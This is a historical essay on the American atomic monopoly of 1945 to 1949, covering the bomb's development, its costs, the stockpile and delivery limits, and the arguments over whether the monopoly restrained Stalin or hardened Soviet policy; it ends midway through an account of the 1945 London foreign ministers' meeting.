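# The American Atomic Monopoly and the Case for Being First with a Dangerous Technology

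## How the United States came to have the bomb alone

The American atomic monopoly was the period in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in Kazakhstan. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin dated its start three weeks later, to the bombing of Hiroshima. By either date, it remains the only time when a single country could use nuclear weapons. Historians and strategists still disagree about whether the lead restrained Stalin or provoked him, and about whether Washington should have done more with it while it lasted. Much of the disagreement depends on how large the American advantage was and what the world would have looked like without it.

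### From fission to the Soviet test

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. A single split releases very little energy, but it also releases neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of splits multiplies very fast in what physicists call a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of this in 1933 and kept it secret because of its possible military uses. After Hahn's discovery, secrecy was unlikely to last, and no country ever had the idea of the bomb to itself. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that three other physicists arrived at Szilard's idea within about a week, and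 that by late April 1939 a Paris team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

The material for a bomb was hard to obtain. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so separating the two takes enormous plants that exploit a tiny difference in mass. The alternative is to run natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can be separated chemically because it is a different element. Plutonium is easier to obtain than uranium-235, but it is harder to explode. A uranium-235 bomb can work by firing one lump into another down a tube. Plutonium starts reacting too early for that, so it needs a shell of carefully shaped explosives to crush it inwards. The United States pursued both routes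 at once.

The United States was late to commit fully to building a bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, and by October Roosevelt had a Uranium Committee, but the whole American effort cost only about $15 million over the next three years. British physicists were ahead on theory. Their government sent Washington the MAUD report, the findings of its own committee on a uranium bomb, but Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, learned this only when he flew to the United States. He took the results straight to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. The United States fully committed in September 1942, when the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge and the government gave the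 work a top priority rating. Most writers use "the Manhattan Project" to mean the effort from that point on.

Britain set its own work aside in 1943 and joined the American project as a junior partner. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, traces both projects to fear of a German bomb, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one.

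Trinity tested the plutonium design. On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki; Japan surrendered five days later (*Early Atomic Air*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) that the supply of enriched uranium and plutonium from the project's factories determined the schedule of the bombings.

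On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed the decree that turned a small Soviet effort into a crash programme. Four years later, with some help from espionage, the programme produced a working bomb. By Gordin's count, the Soviet test was the ninth nuclear explosion, and the Americans had set off the first eight.

### What the bomb cost

Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, guessed that the expanded project would cost $400 million when he obtained Roosevelt's approval for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* puts the final cost at some $2 billion, about five times as much. Ord counts spending only up to August 1945 and gets $1.83 billion, or about 0.75 per cent of one year's American GDP. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Ord's total includes $76 million for converting bombers and training their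 crews. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the same sum among figures in 1996 dollars, so Ord may have overstated the total, but by a few per cent at most.

These amounts were modest compared with the cost of the whole war. Ord puts the bomb's cost at nine days of American war spending, and the country spent about three times as much on tanks.

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended. Writers often give the total as 125,310, but that is the number of people contractors employed at the project's peak in June 1944, about one American in a thousand. Wellerstein's estimate is higher because it allows for constant turnover, which averaged 20 per cent a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State.

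Few of them did any physics. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) attributes about 80 per cent of the spending to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Physicists in several countries understood the principles, but in 1945 only the United States had the very large factories required and the practical knowledge of how to run them. A rival would need years to build the same. But the project cost less than 1 per cent of one year's American GDP, so the expense did not put the bomb beyond the reach of another great power that was sure it could be built, even one with a much poorer economy.

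### What the monopoly consisted of

Few people in the American government or armed forces knew at the time how many bombs the country had. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) made public the full stockpile figures for the early years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

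| Year | Weapons, official count | Total yield in megatons, official count | Weapons at end of year, NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two counts almost certainly come from the same data. Every NRDC figure in the table is the midpoint between the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. NRDC seems to have read the official numbers as mid-year counts and estimated December totals from them. That reading is plausible, since Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) plots the official series by fiscal year, and the American fiscal year then ended on 30 June. It would put the stockpile at somewhat more than 170 at the time of the Soviet test. The 1945 entry does not fit, however, because no bomb had yet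 gone off by the end of that June. The Department of Energy also warns that it may revise its numbers. Either way, the United States had a handful of bombs for the first two years and passed a hundred only in the last year or so of the monopoly.

Delivering the bombs to the Soviet Union was another problem. Until mid-1948 the only aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb was the B-29, and only some B-29s had the necessary modifications. Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, puts the number of modified aircraft at about thirty to thirty-five from 1946 to mid-1948, all in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts only twenty-two in 1947. None of them could reach Soviet targets from American soil, so an attack would have required overseas bases. The B-36, with a range of 7,200 miles, began to enter service in June 1948, but in small numbers and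 with inexperienced crews.

The bombs came in pieces, and in 1948 a team of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one. All the Air Force's teams together could ready two a day, so the fifty bombs of 1948 would have taken them twenty-five days. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the bombs, so the Air Force did not have them on hand.

Bombing accuracy was also poor. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bombing force, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target. Over 303 bombing runs, the circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs fall, was 10,100 feet. In September 1945 the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had built the bomb, had estimated that the radius of destruction at Hiroshima was roughly 7,000 feet. More than half of LeMay's bombs would therefore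 have landed too far from their targets to destroy them.

War plans assumed a larger arsenal than the United States had. Broiler, a 1947 plan, called for dropping thirty-four bombs on twenty-four Soviet cities, seven of them on Moscow, and repeating the attack if the first round did not suffice. Battle notes that the plan assumed a stockpile of at least a hundred bombs, though the United States had barely fifty in June 1948, and that Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

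The Soviet Union had the advantage on the ground. American intelligence estimated that the Red Army had about 175 divisions and could mobilise 320 in thirty days. The United States had the equivalent of two combat divisions in Germany in 1948, and in March 1949 the British estimated that the West had about ten divisions and some brigades in all to meet an attack. A policy paper that President Harry Truman approved in November 1948 assumed that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American planners expected to retreat first, bomb Soviet industry over a long campaign, and then raise an army to retake the Continent. They did not think the bombs alone would defeat the Soviet Union.

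Avey concedes that some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength but maintains that Western Europe was still indefensible. However, the Soviet Union had no long-range air force or ocean-going navy and could not seriously harm American territory.

Battle calls the early American arsenal a paper tiger, which is a fair description of what it could have done in the first week of a war but a less fair judgement of its political effect. Fifty bombs would still have killed a great many people, even if delivered slowly and inaccurately. Avey concludes that Soviet leaders played down the danger in public but privately feared an American nuclear strike if war came.

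### Terms of the argument

Most claims about the monopoly concern threats. Deterrence means using a threat to keep an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, was describing deterrence when he argued that only fear of atomic retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent do something, or stop or undo something it has already begun. After Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, a threat by Truman to bomb Moscow unless Stalin reopened them would have been compellence. Compellence is usually harder to achieve because the opponent has to give way publicly, whereas a deterred government can always say that it never meant to act.

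Atomic diplomacy is the use of the bomb as a threat, open or implied, to gain concessions in negotiation. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave a crude example in September 1945, when he reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that unless the stalling stopped he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket".

A monopoly differs from nuclear superiority, which means having more or better weapons than a rival that also has some. The United States had a monopoly in 1948, with fifty bombs. In 1950 it had 299 bombs but only superiority, and it now faced an opponent that might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

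A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes only from having a technology before rivals do. A concession that Stalin made in 1946 because he had no bomb, and would have refused in 1950 when he had one, would count. The destruction of Hiroshima is a less obvious case, because the American bomb would have been just as destructive if the Soviet Union had got its own that same month. Whatever the attack achieved against Japan was therefore a gain from having the weapon, and only partly, if at all, from having it first. Arguments for the monopoly often treat these two kinds of gain as the same.

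### Better for whom, and than what

Was the monopoly beneficial? The question has no answer until one says for whom, over what period, and compared with what.

If the bomb made Stalin more careful over Berlin, that was good for West Berliners and the American government. It did nothing for Poles already under Soviet control, and Soviet citizens, whose ruined country was paying for a crash atomic programme, might have weighed the benefits and harms differently. Any assessment of the bomb's effect on the world as a whole should also include the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

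The choice of period can also reverse a verdict. Someone who stops at August 1949 sees four years in which the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight. By 1961 the American stockpile alone had reached 22,229 weapons, and anyone who stops there has to decide how much of that growth to attribute to the way the arms race began.

The comparison does the most work, and writers often leave it unstated. Two people can agree on every event of the 1940s and still disagree about the monopoly, because one is measuring it against a Nazi bomb and the other against a world in which nobody had a bomb until the 1950s. Claims of this kind are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had some past event gone differently, and some of the alternatives were a good deal likelier than others. Five of them cover most of the argument:

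- Germany gets the bomb first. This was the fear that started the British and American projects, and almost any other outcome looks good beside it. How much weight it deserves depends on how near Germany ever came, and on what the Allies could have known about that at the time.
- The Soviet Union gets it first. The Soviet effort was small before August 1945, so this case needs either a much earlier Soviet commitment or an American decision not to build. It is the natural comparison for anyone who thinks that the character of the government holding the weapon matters more than the number of governments that hold it.
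- Both superpowers get it at about the same time. Here the United States still has a bomb, and what disappears is the interval in which it had the only one. This is the cleanest test of a first-mover advantage in the strict sense.
- Everyone gets it later. This is less fanciful than it sounds, given how long the American committee drifted and how much turned on Oliphant's journey. A July 2020 entry in the *Post archives* of Wellerstein's blog raises a near relative of it, asking whether the world would be better or worse off had the first test been a flop.
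- The United States gets it first, as it did, and follows a different policy. Truman might have pushed harder for international control, which would have placed the dangerous stages of the technology under an international body instead of national governments. He might also have gone the other way and used the interval for threats, or for a preventive war, one begun now because the opponent is expected to be stronger later. On this comparison the fact of the lead stays fixed and only the use that Washington made of it is in question.

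## The case that an American monopoly made the world safer

Most defences of the monopoly begin from the thought that somebody worse might have had the bomb instead. President Truman put it that way on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. In the text that the history site Bunk reproduces, he thanked God that the bomb had come "to us, instead of to our enemies" and called on Americans to act as its trustees. Winston Churchill, who had lost office as British prime minister two weeks earlier, made the same case at greater length over the next five years. Historians have since added arguments about European recovery and about the habits that grew up around the weapon. Put together, the argument has four premises:

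1. Someone was going to build the bomb, so an American refusal would have changed who had it first, and when, but not whether it existed.
2. Of the countries that might have been first, the United States was the least dangerous.
3. The American bomb protected Western Europe while its armies were weak and its governments were rebuilding their economies.
4. The United States used its years alone with the bomb to set habits of restraint, which outlasted the monopoly.

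Of the four claims, only those about Western Europe and restraint describe a first-mover advantage in the strict sense. The other two would justify the United States having the bomb, but not being the only country to have it.

### Who else might have been first

*Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* records that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all decided during the war to build a bomb. In an August 1945 speech, printed in ibiblio's *Where Do We Stand* (1945), Churchill said that nothing could stop research in any country, but that no country could improvise the immense plants a bomb required. Time's *U.S. & THE WORLD* quotes Truman as saying that Americans now knew how close their enemies had come to finding the bomb. If he meant Germany, he was wrong, since it had given up on a serious effort in 1942. There is a strong case that the bomb would have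 been built eventually, but a much weaker one that it was bound to arrive in 1945, because building it by then took an American wartime budget and a mistaken fear of a German bomb.

The best-known argument that it mattered who held the bomb is in *Winston Churchill Speech* (1946), Churchill's "iron curtain" address at Fulton, Missouri. He said that nobody slept worse because the bomb was largely in American hands, but that people would not have slept so soundly if a Communist or neo-Fascist state had held the monopoly, because fear alone might have let that state force its system on the democracies. Churchill called the monopoly a "breathing space" and expected the American lead to outlast it. He thought that, with enough effort, the West could stay far enough ahead to deter anyone else from using the bomb or threatening to. He also expected a world organisation to take charge of the bomb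 one day, though he thought it madness to hand it over in 1946.

How bad a Soviet monopoly would have been depends on what Stalin wanted, and the evidence on that is mixed. Abrahamson, in an essay on the Army's first bomb-assembly teams, lists the Soviet conduct that had alarmed Washington by early 1946: gains at the expense of China and Japan, a delayed withdrawal from Iran, and pressure on Turkey for bases along the Straits. He also quotes a cable from Moscow by the American diplomat George Kennan, who said the Soviet leadership was fanatically committed to the belief that it could reach no lasting accommodation with the United States. But Kennan also wrote in that cable that Soviet power avoided unnecessary risks and withdrew quickly when it met strong resistance. General Dwight Eisenhower told the government in April 1947 that the Russians would not start a war within five years except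 through stupidity or blunder. Churchill admitted at Fulton that nobody knew what the Soviet Union intended or where its ambitions stopped.

Stalin's conduct before August 1945 is a better guide to what he would have done with a nuclear monopoly than his conduct afterward, when he was dealing with a country that had the bomb. When he pulled his troops out of Iran in 1946, for example, he may have been showing limited aims or giving way to a stronger power. In 1939 and 1940, with Hitler's agreement and no other great power in a position to stop him, he annexed eastern Poland and the Baltic states and attacked Finland. He seems to have been careful only with strong opponents, and a Soviet monopoly would have made many more countries weak by comparison.

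The military balance supports Churchill's comparison even without assumptions about Stalin's character. The bomb compensated the United States for having very few troops in Europe, while the Soviet Union would have added it to the strongest army on the Continent. American war plans depended on holding Britain and returning from there, and a few Soviet bombs on British ports and airfields could have made that impossible. On this comparison, the United States was probably a much safer owner. But a Soviet monopoly was never close to happening, and the comparison does not show whether both countries getting the bomb at the same time would have been worse than an American lead.

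### Churchill's claim about Western Europe

Churchill made his strongest claims during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. On 9 October 1948 he told the Conservative Party conference at Llandudno that only the American bomb stood between Europe and complete subjugation to Communist tyranny. According to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Churchill Speaks Out*, he added that the Americans would be murdering human freedom and committing suicide if they agreed to destroy their stock of bombs. He was willing to discuss international control, but only after the Soviet Union had left Eastern Europe, freed its German and Japanese prisoners and opened its territory to ordinary travel. To meet these conditions, Stalin would have had to give up most of what he had won in the war.

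On 31 March 1949 Churchill repeated the claim at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The official text, Churchill's *March 31, 1949* (1949), calls it "certain that Europe would have been communized and London under bombardment" without the American deterrent. When a reporter later asked whether he would like to elaborate, Churchill asked whether the remark did not stand better "in its naked simplicity", according to Coben (1949), a socialist writer who thought it an admission that the existing order was bankrupt.

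Churchill was claiming both that Stalin meant to attack and that the bomb stopped him, but he gave no direct evidence for either. Elsewhere in the MIT speech he gave a different explanation for Soviet hostility, saying that the men in the Kremlin feared the friendship of the West more than its enmity because free contact with the outside world would undermine their hold on their own people. That fear gave them good reason to seal their borders, but it doesn't show that they were about to bomb London. Churchill also thought they wanted to rule the world, but "certain" was still much too strong. The crises of 1945 to 1950 are a better test of his claim than his confidence in it.

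The Llandudno speech also treated two dangers as one: Communist "machinations" and the Russian armies behind them. An atomic threat might deter an invasion, but it seems unlikely to stop a party from taking over a government from within, as the Czechoslovak Communists did in February 1948. Some American hawks were bitter about this limit. *Sword and Shield*, a 1959 US Naval Institute article, accepted that the monopoly had spared the country a war but complained that the West had "lost one third of the world" while it lasted.

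Churchill's view barely changed when the monopoly ended. In February 1950, some months after the Soviet test, Papers Past reports him calling American superiority in the bomb, "if not indeed almost a monopoly", the surest guarantee of world peace. He seems to have cared more about America's lead than about whether it was the only country with the bomb.

### Cover for recovery, and for allies

A more careful version of the argument is that the bomb let Western governments spend money on economic recovery that they would otherwise have needed for defence. This version does not depend on the Soviet Union having planned an invasion. Abrahamson notes that the American army shrank from eight million to four million within five months of Japan's surrender. Rebuilding American forces would have competed for money with the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe about $13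 billion between 1948 and 1952. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, recognised that skimping on defence to pay for European recovery was "a calculated risk". He relied on American sea power, industrial capacity and sole possession of the bomb to offset it.

Freedman and Michaels (2019) argue in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* that while the monopoly lasted, the United States could avoid hard choices about strategy, because distance protected it from invasion and the bomb was expected to defeat an aggressor without heavy fighting. This seems to me the best-supported benefit of the monopoly, since it requires only that officials felt protected, and Forrestal's diary shows that he, one of the most important of them, did.

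Much of that confidence came from ignorance. Military planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred bombs, many times the number in the stockpile. Someone who was in the room when Truman learned the true state of the arsenal in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray". When twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, the Americans could use the bomb to punish an attack on Western Europe but, according to their own war plans, not to prevent its occupation.

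Events after the monopoly ended offer some indirect evidence that it had restrained Moscow. The chapter *NSC-68* in the book *America's Cold Warrior* reports that American officials in 1950 thought the Soviet Union had become more willing to take risks, possibly including the local use of force, partly because it now had the bomb. If they were right, Stalin had been more cautious before he had it. But they were also pressing for a much larger defence budget, and the Communist victory in China in 1949 had given Stalin another reason to be bold.

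Some scholars also credit American protection with giving allies who trusted it less reason to build their own bombs. West Germany is the usual example. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons as part of the settlement that brought his country into NATO. Lahti's dissertation on West Germany's nuclear status discusses that promise together with the American and British security guarantees and their commitments to keep troops on the Continent. But the monopoly had ended with the Soviet test five years earlier, so the credit belongs to the alliance and to American superiority.

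The American monopoly protected Britain, the closest American ally, but Britain chose not to rely on it even while it lasted. A British government history blog, *What's the context* (2021), describes Washington in early 1946 as stalling on atomic cooperation and resisting British plans for a large plant, which the prime minister, Clement Attlee, considered essential. Later that year Congress shut Britain out of American atomic secrets. Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Even Churchill, who firmly believed in American protection, complained in February 1950 that it was very odd Britain had not yet managed to make one. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

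### The argument from restraint

For four years, the United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union without fear of atomic retaliation, and it did not attack. Defenders of the monopoly see this as the best evidence that the right country built the bomb first. They point to the law, the president's conduct and a lasting norm.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians. An earlier bill, which the War Department favoured, would have left officers with much more influence. Under the Act, the armed forces could take custody of bombs only on the president's order. Forrestal asked for that order in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, and Truman refused. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, wrote in his journal that Truman had said the bomb was not a military weapon, because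 it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

Truman seems to have come to this view quickly. In *When the president said yes to the bomb*, Slavin finds from Truman's papers that he at first believed the bombs would somehow strike only combatants. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and he never used the bomb again.

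Non-use then became something like a rule. The economist Thomas Schelling, who returned to the subject in his 2005 Nobel lecture, saw it as a convention that works because it is simple. Governments can argue about which nuclear weapons are too large or which targets are acceptable, but everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has been used at all. Each year without use made the convention more valuable and harder to break. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), puts more weight on moral revulsion. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none.

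Tannenwald's history also complicates the claim that American leaders set the habit. Protest movements, governments without nuclear weapons and Soviet propaganda helped make the bomb shameful, often against the wishes of American officials who wanted to treat it like any other weapon. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was still looking for ways to remove the taboo. That year, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *Addendum to Eisenhower's New Look*, President Eisenhower alarmed Churchill by proposing, as part of his effort to end the Korean War, that the United States announce it would "feel free to use the atomic bomb".

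Critics say the United States held back during the monopoly years simply because it had few bombs and doubted that using them would win a war. The Harmon Report, an official study from May 1949, concluded that the planned atomic offensive could kill about 2.7 million people and still fail to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Truman had not renounced the bomb, either. NSC-30, a policy paper from September 1948, required the armed forces to be ready to use it promptly and left the decision to him. Coben quotes him as saying the following spring that he would not hesitate if the welfare of the United States and the world's democracies were at stake. In August 1945, when the government expected the bomb to help win a war, it dropped two within a month of the first test.

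I think this objection is right about 1946 and 1947, when an attack would have been close to pointless. It is weaker for the Korean War, when the United States had hundreds of bombs, faced opponents with none and still did not use them. But by then the Soviet Union had a bomb too, and fear of a wider war was reason enough for caution. The best test of American character would be a period when the United States had a large arsenal and no nuclear rival, which lasted about a year and ended in August 1949.

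Even if character explains the restraint, it was the character of one government, and mostly of one president. At MIT, Churchill offered a second case, Britain's command of the sea in the nineteenth century, which he called a trust faithfully discharged in the general interest. The Chinese, whose ports the Royal Navy forced open in the war of 1839 to 1842, had reason to disagree. Churchill's own views also weaken the case that democratic leaders are restrained, since according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, he wanted the Americans to use their lead for a "showdown" with Moscow. The wider nuclear record also does not show that democracies are more restrained than dictatorships. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea have never used a nuclear weapon in war, and the United States, a democracy, is the only country that has. But all three dictatorships acquired the bomb when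 another country could already retaliate, so nobody has seen how a dictatorship would behave with a monopoly.

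## The case that the monopoly hardened Soviet policy and sped up the arms race

Several people who had worked on the bomb, or supervised the work, warned that the American lead would make Stalin suspicious and hard to deal with. They said this in 1944 and 1945, before the Cold War had set in, so they were not speaking with hindsight. Churchill, by contrast, believed that the lead kept Stalin careful.

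### The people who predicted it

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the American and British project when he reached England. Within months he was pressing both governments to think about what would follow the project. In a July 1944 memorandum, parts of which he later published in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without a timely agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He expected simpler methods of production to put the bomb within reach of any large industrial country. He also had friends among Soviet physicists and, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things then stood.

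Bohr wanted the allies to consult one another before any question of using the bomb arose. By March 1945 he was proposing that every country have full access to scientific discoveries and open its major industrial and military enterprises to international control. A standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date. Stalin would have had to open a country that he kept closed, but Bohr argued that the common danger gave every government a reason to accept what it would otherwise refuse.

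Bohr put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in person in 1944 and persuaded neither. On 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to controlling it. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name.) They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bush and his colleague James Conant had meanwhile reached conclusions close to Bohr's. They thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, and they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. According to the project history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, neither Bush nor Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, sent the proposal on to Roosevelt.

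In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the fullest of the early warnings. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered how the United States might stay safe by staying ahead, and found no way that would work for long. Secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists already understood the fundamentals. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some of its own. The United States could build the most bombs, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack, and a rival who felt outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The scientists expected the race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other countries would then need three or four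 years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

The committee therefore advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They thought a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if others accepted controls. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound.

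Franck and his colleagues also considered what the United States should do if agreement was impossible. In that case they wanted to lengthen the American lead, and they advised putting off even a demonstration so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing whether a bomb could work. Both halves of their advice weighed against bombing Hiroshima, but they had little else in common, since the first depended on openness and the second on secrecy. They conceded that continued secret work might itself arouse distrust. The committee advising Truman on the bomb reconsidered the question on 21 June and stood by its recommendation to use it.

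Stimson came round to a similar view only after the war. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) recalled that in July he had doubted it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He had since decided that the United States could not use the bomb to make the Soviet Union more liberal, and that trying would make agreement less likely. He warned that if Washington went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own bomb. He thought it mattered much less whether they took four years or twenty to build it than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded.

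Stimson's proposal was more specific than Bohr's. After talking to the British, the United States would go directly to Moscow and offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He offered little evidence that it would succeed beyond the maxim that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him, and Stalin's record gave little support for that.

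When Stimson presented the plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office, the discussion drifted to whether the United States should give away atomic information. OSTI cites polls from that month in which about 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets. On 8 October Truman told reporters that the United States would keep the engineering details to itself. TASS, the Soviet news agency, included his statement in its digest of the foreign press. In November he joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in proposing a United Nations commission, which led to the Baruch Plan. Stimson had warned against starting with a general international scheme because he thought Moscow would not take it seriously.

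### What Stalin could see

These warnings rest on a claim about how a leader reacts when an ally has a decisive weapon and keeps it from him. By the summer of 1945, Stalin knew from spies inside the bomb project that the Americans had brought Britain in and kept the Soviet Union out. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told him only that the United States had a new and unusually powerful weapon. The Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* reprints a passage in which Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, recalled Truman saying later that Stalin did not seem to have any idea what he was talking about. Truman was very probably mistaken, given what Soviet intelligence had already sent home.

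Two days later the United States, Britain and China issued their ultimatum to Japan. Molotov complained that his government had heard of it only after its release. According to American minutes reproduced in *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)*, Byrnes replied that Washington had not wished to embarrass the Soviet Union, since it was not at war with Japan. Soviet troops were then moving to the Far East to join the war, and Moscow declared war on Japan two days after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

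Holloway concludes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that, whatever Truman intended, Stalin regarded the bombing as an anti-Soviet move, meant to deprive him of gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand in the peace settlement. He responded on 20 August 1945 with a State Defense Committee decree, *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices*. It put Lavrenty Beria, long the head of the secret police, in charge of a nine-man committee with authority over all atomic work, from laboratory research to the search for uranium. The other members included Georgy Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the party, and the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa.

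Building a bomb would take years, and in the meantime Stalin had to decide how to behave toward a country that already had one. If he believed that the Americans meant to use it to extract concessions, any concession would suggest that the method worked and invite another demand. He therefore had a reason to refuse things he might otherwise have traded. This fits his response to an American request for a permanent base. Two days after the decree, Molotov (1945) cabled the Soviet ambassador in Washington the text of Stalin's reply, which said that neither he nor his colleagues could understand how such a demand had arisen. Truman had just turned down a Soviet proposal to take the Japanese surrender on Hokkaido, and Stalin did not land troops there. He refused the base when refusing would lose him only goodwill, but gave way on Hokkaido, where pressing on might have meant a fight with American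 forces.

Soviet leaders kept up an appearance of confidence in public. In 1947 Molotov told an audience at the Bolshoi Theatre that the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". The first Soviet test was nearly two years away, and Time judged that he was speaking mainly for a Soviet audience.

### The London meeting

The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met in London from 11 September to 2 October 1945 to begin drafting peace treaties with Germany's former allies. It was the first major negotiation since Hiroshima. Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviets more amenable, and Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going to London with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". Molotov joked about the threat, asking whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and Byrnes gave his "hip pocket" reply. The ministers agreed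 on almost nothing.

Soviet telegrams from the meeting show that the two sides were quarrelling over Japan, Romania and Bulgaria. On 26 September, Stalin (1945), in *Telegram from the Chairman Council of the People's Commissars, I.V. Stalin*, called it "the pinnacle of arrogance" that the British and Americans would not discuss an Allied council to supervise the occupation of Japan. Two days later, Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov*, agreed with him that it was better for the meeting to fail than to make significant concessions. Molotov wanted either that council or American recognition of the Soviet-backed governments in Romania and Bulgaria. He thought he had the stronger bargaining position because Byrnes badly wanted to go home with a success.

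The meeting finally broke down over procedure. On the opening day Molotov had agreed that France and China could join the discussion of all the treaties, though not vote on them, but Stalin made him take this back. On 2 October, Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR*, described Byrnes and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressing him late into the night to let the agreement stand. He guessed that they wanted to wreck the meeting and blame him.

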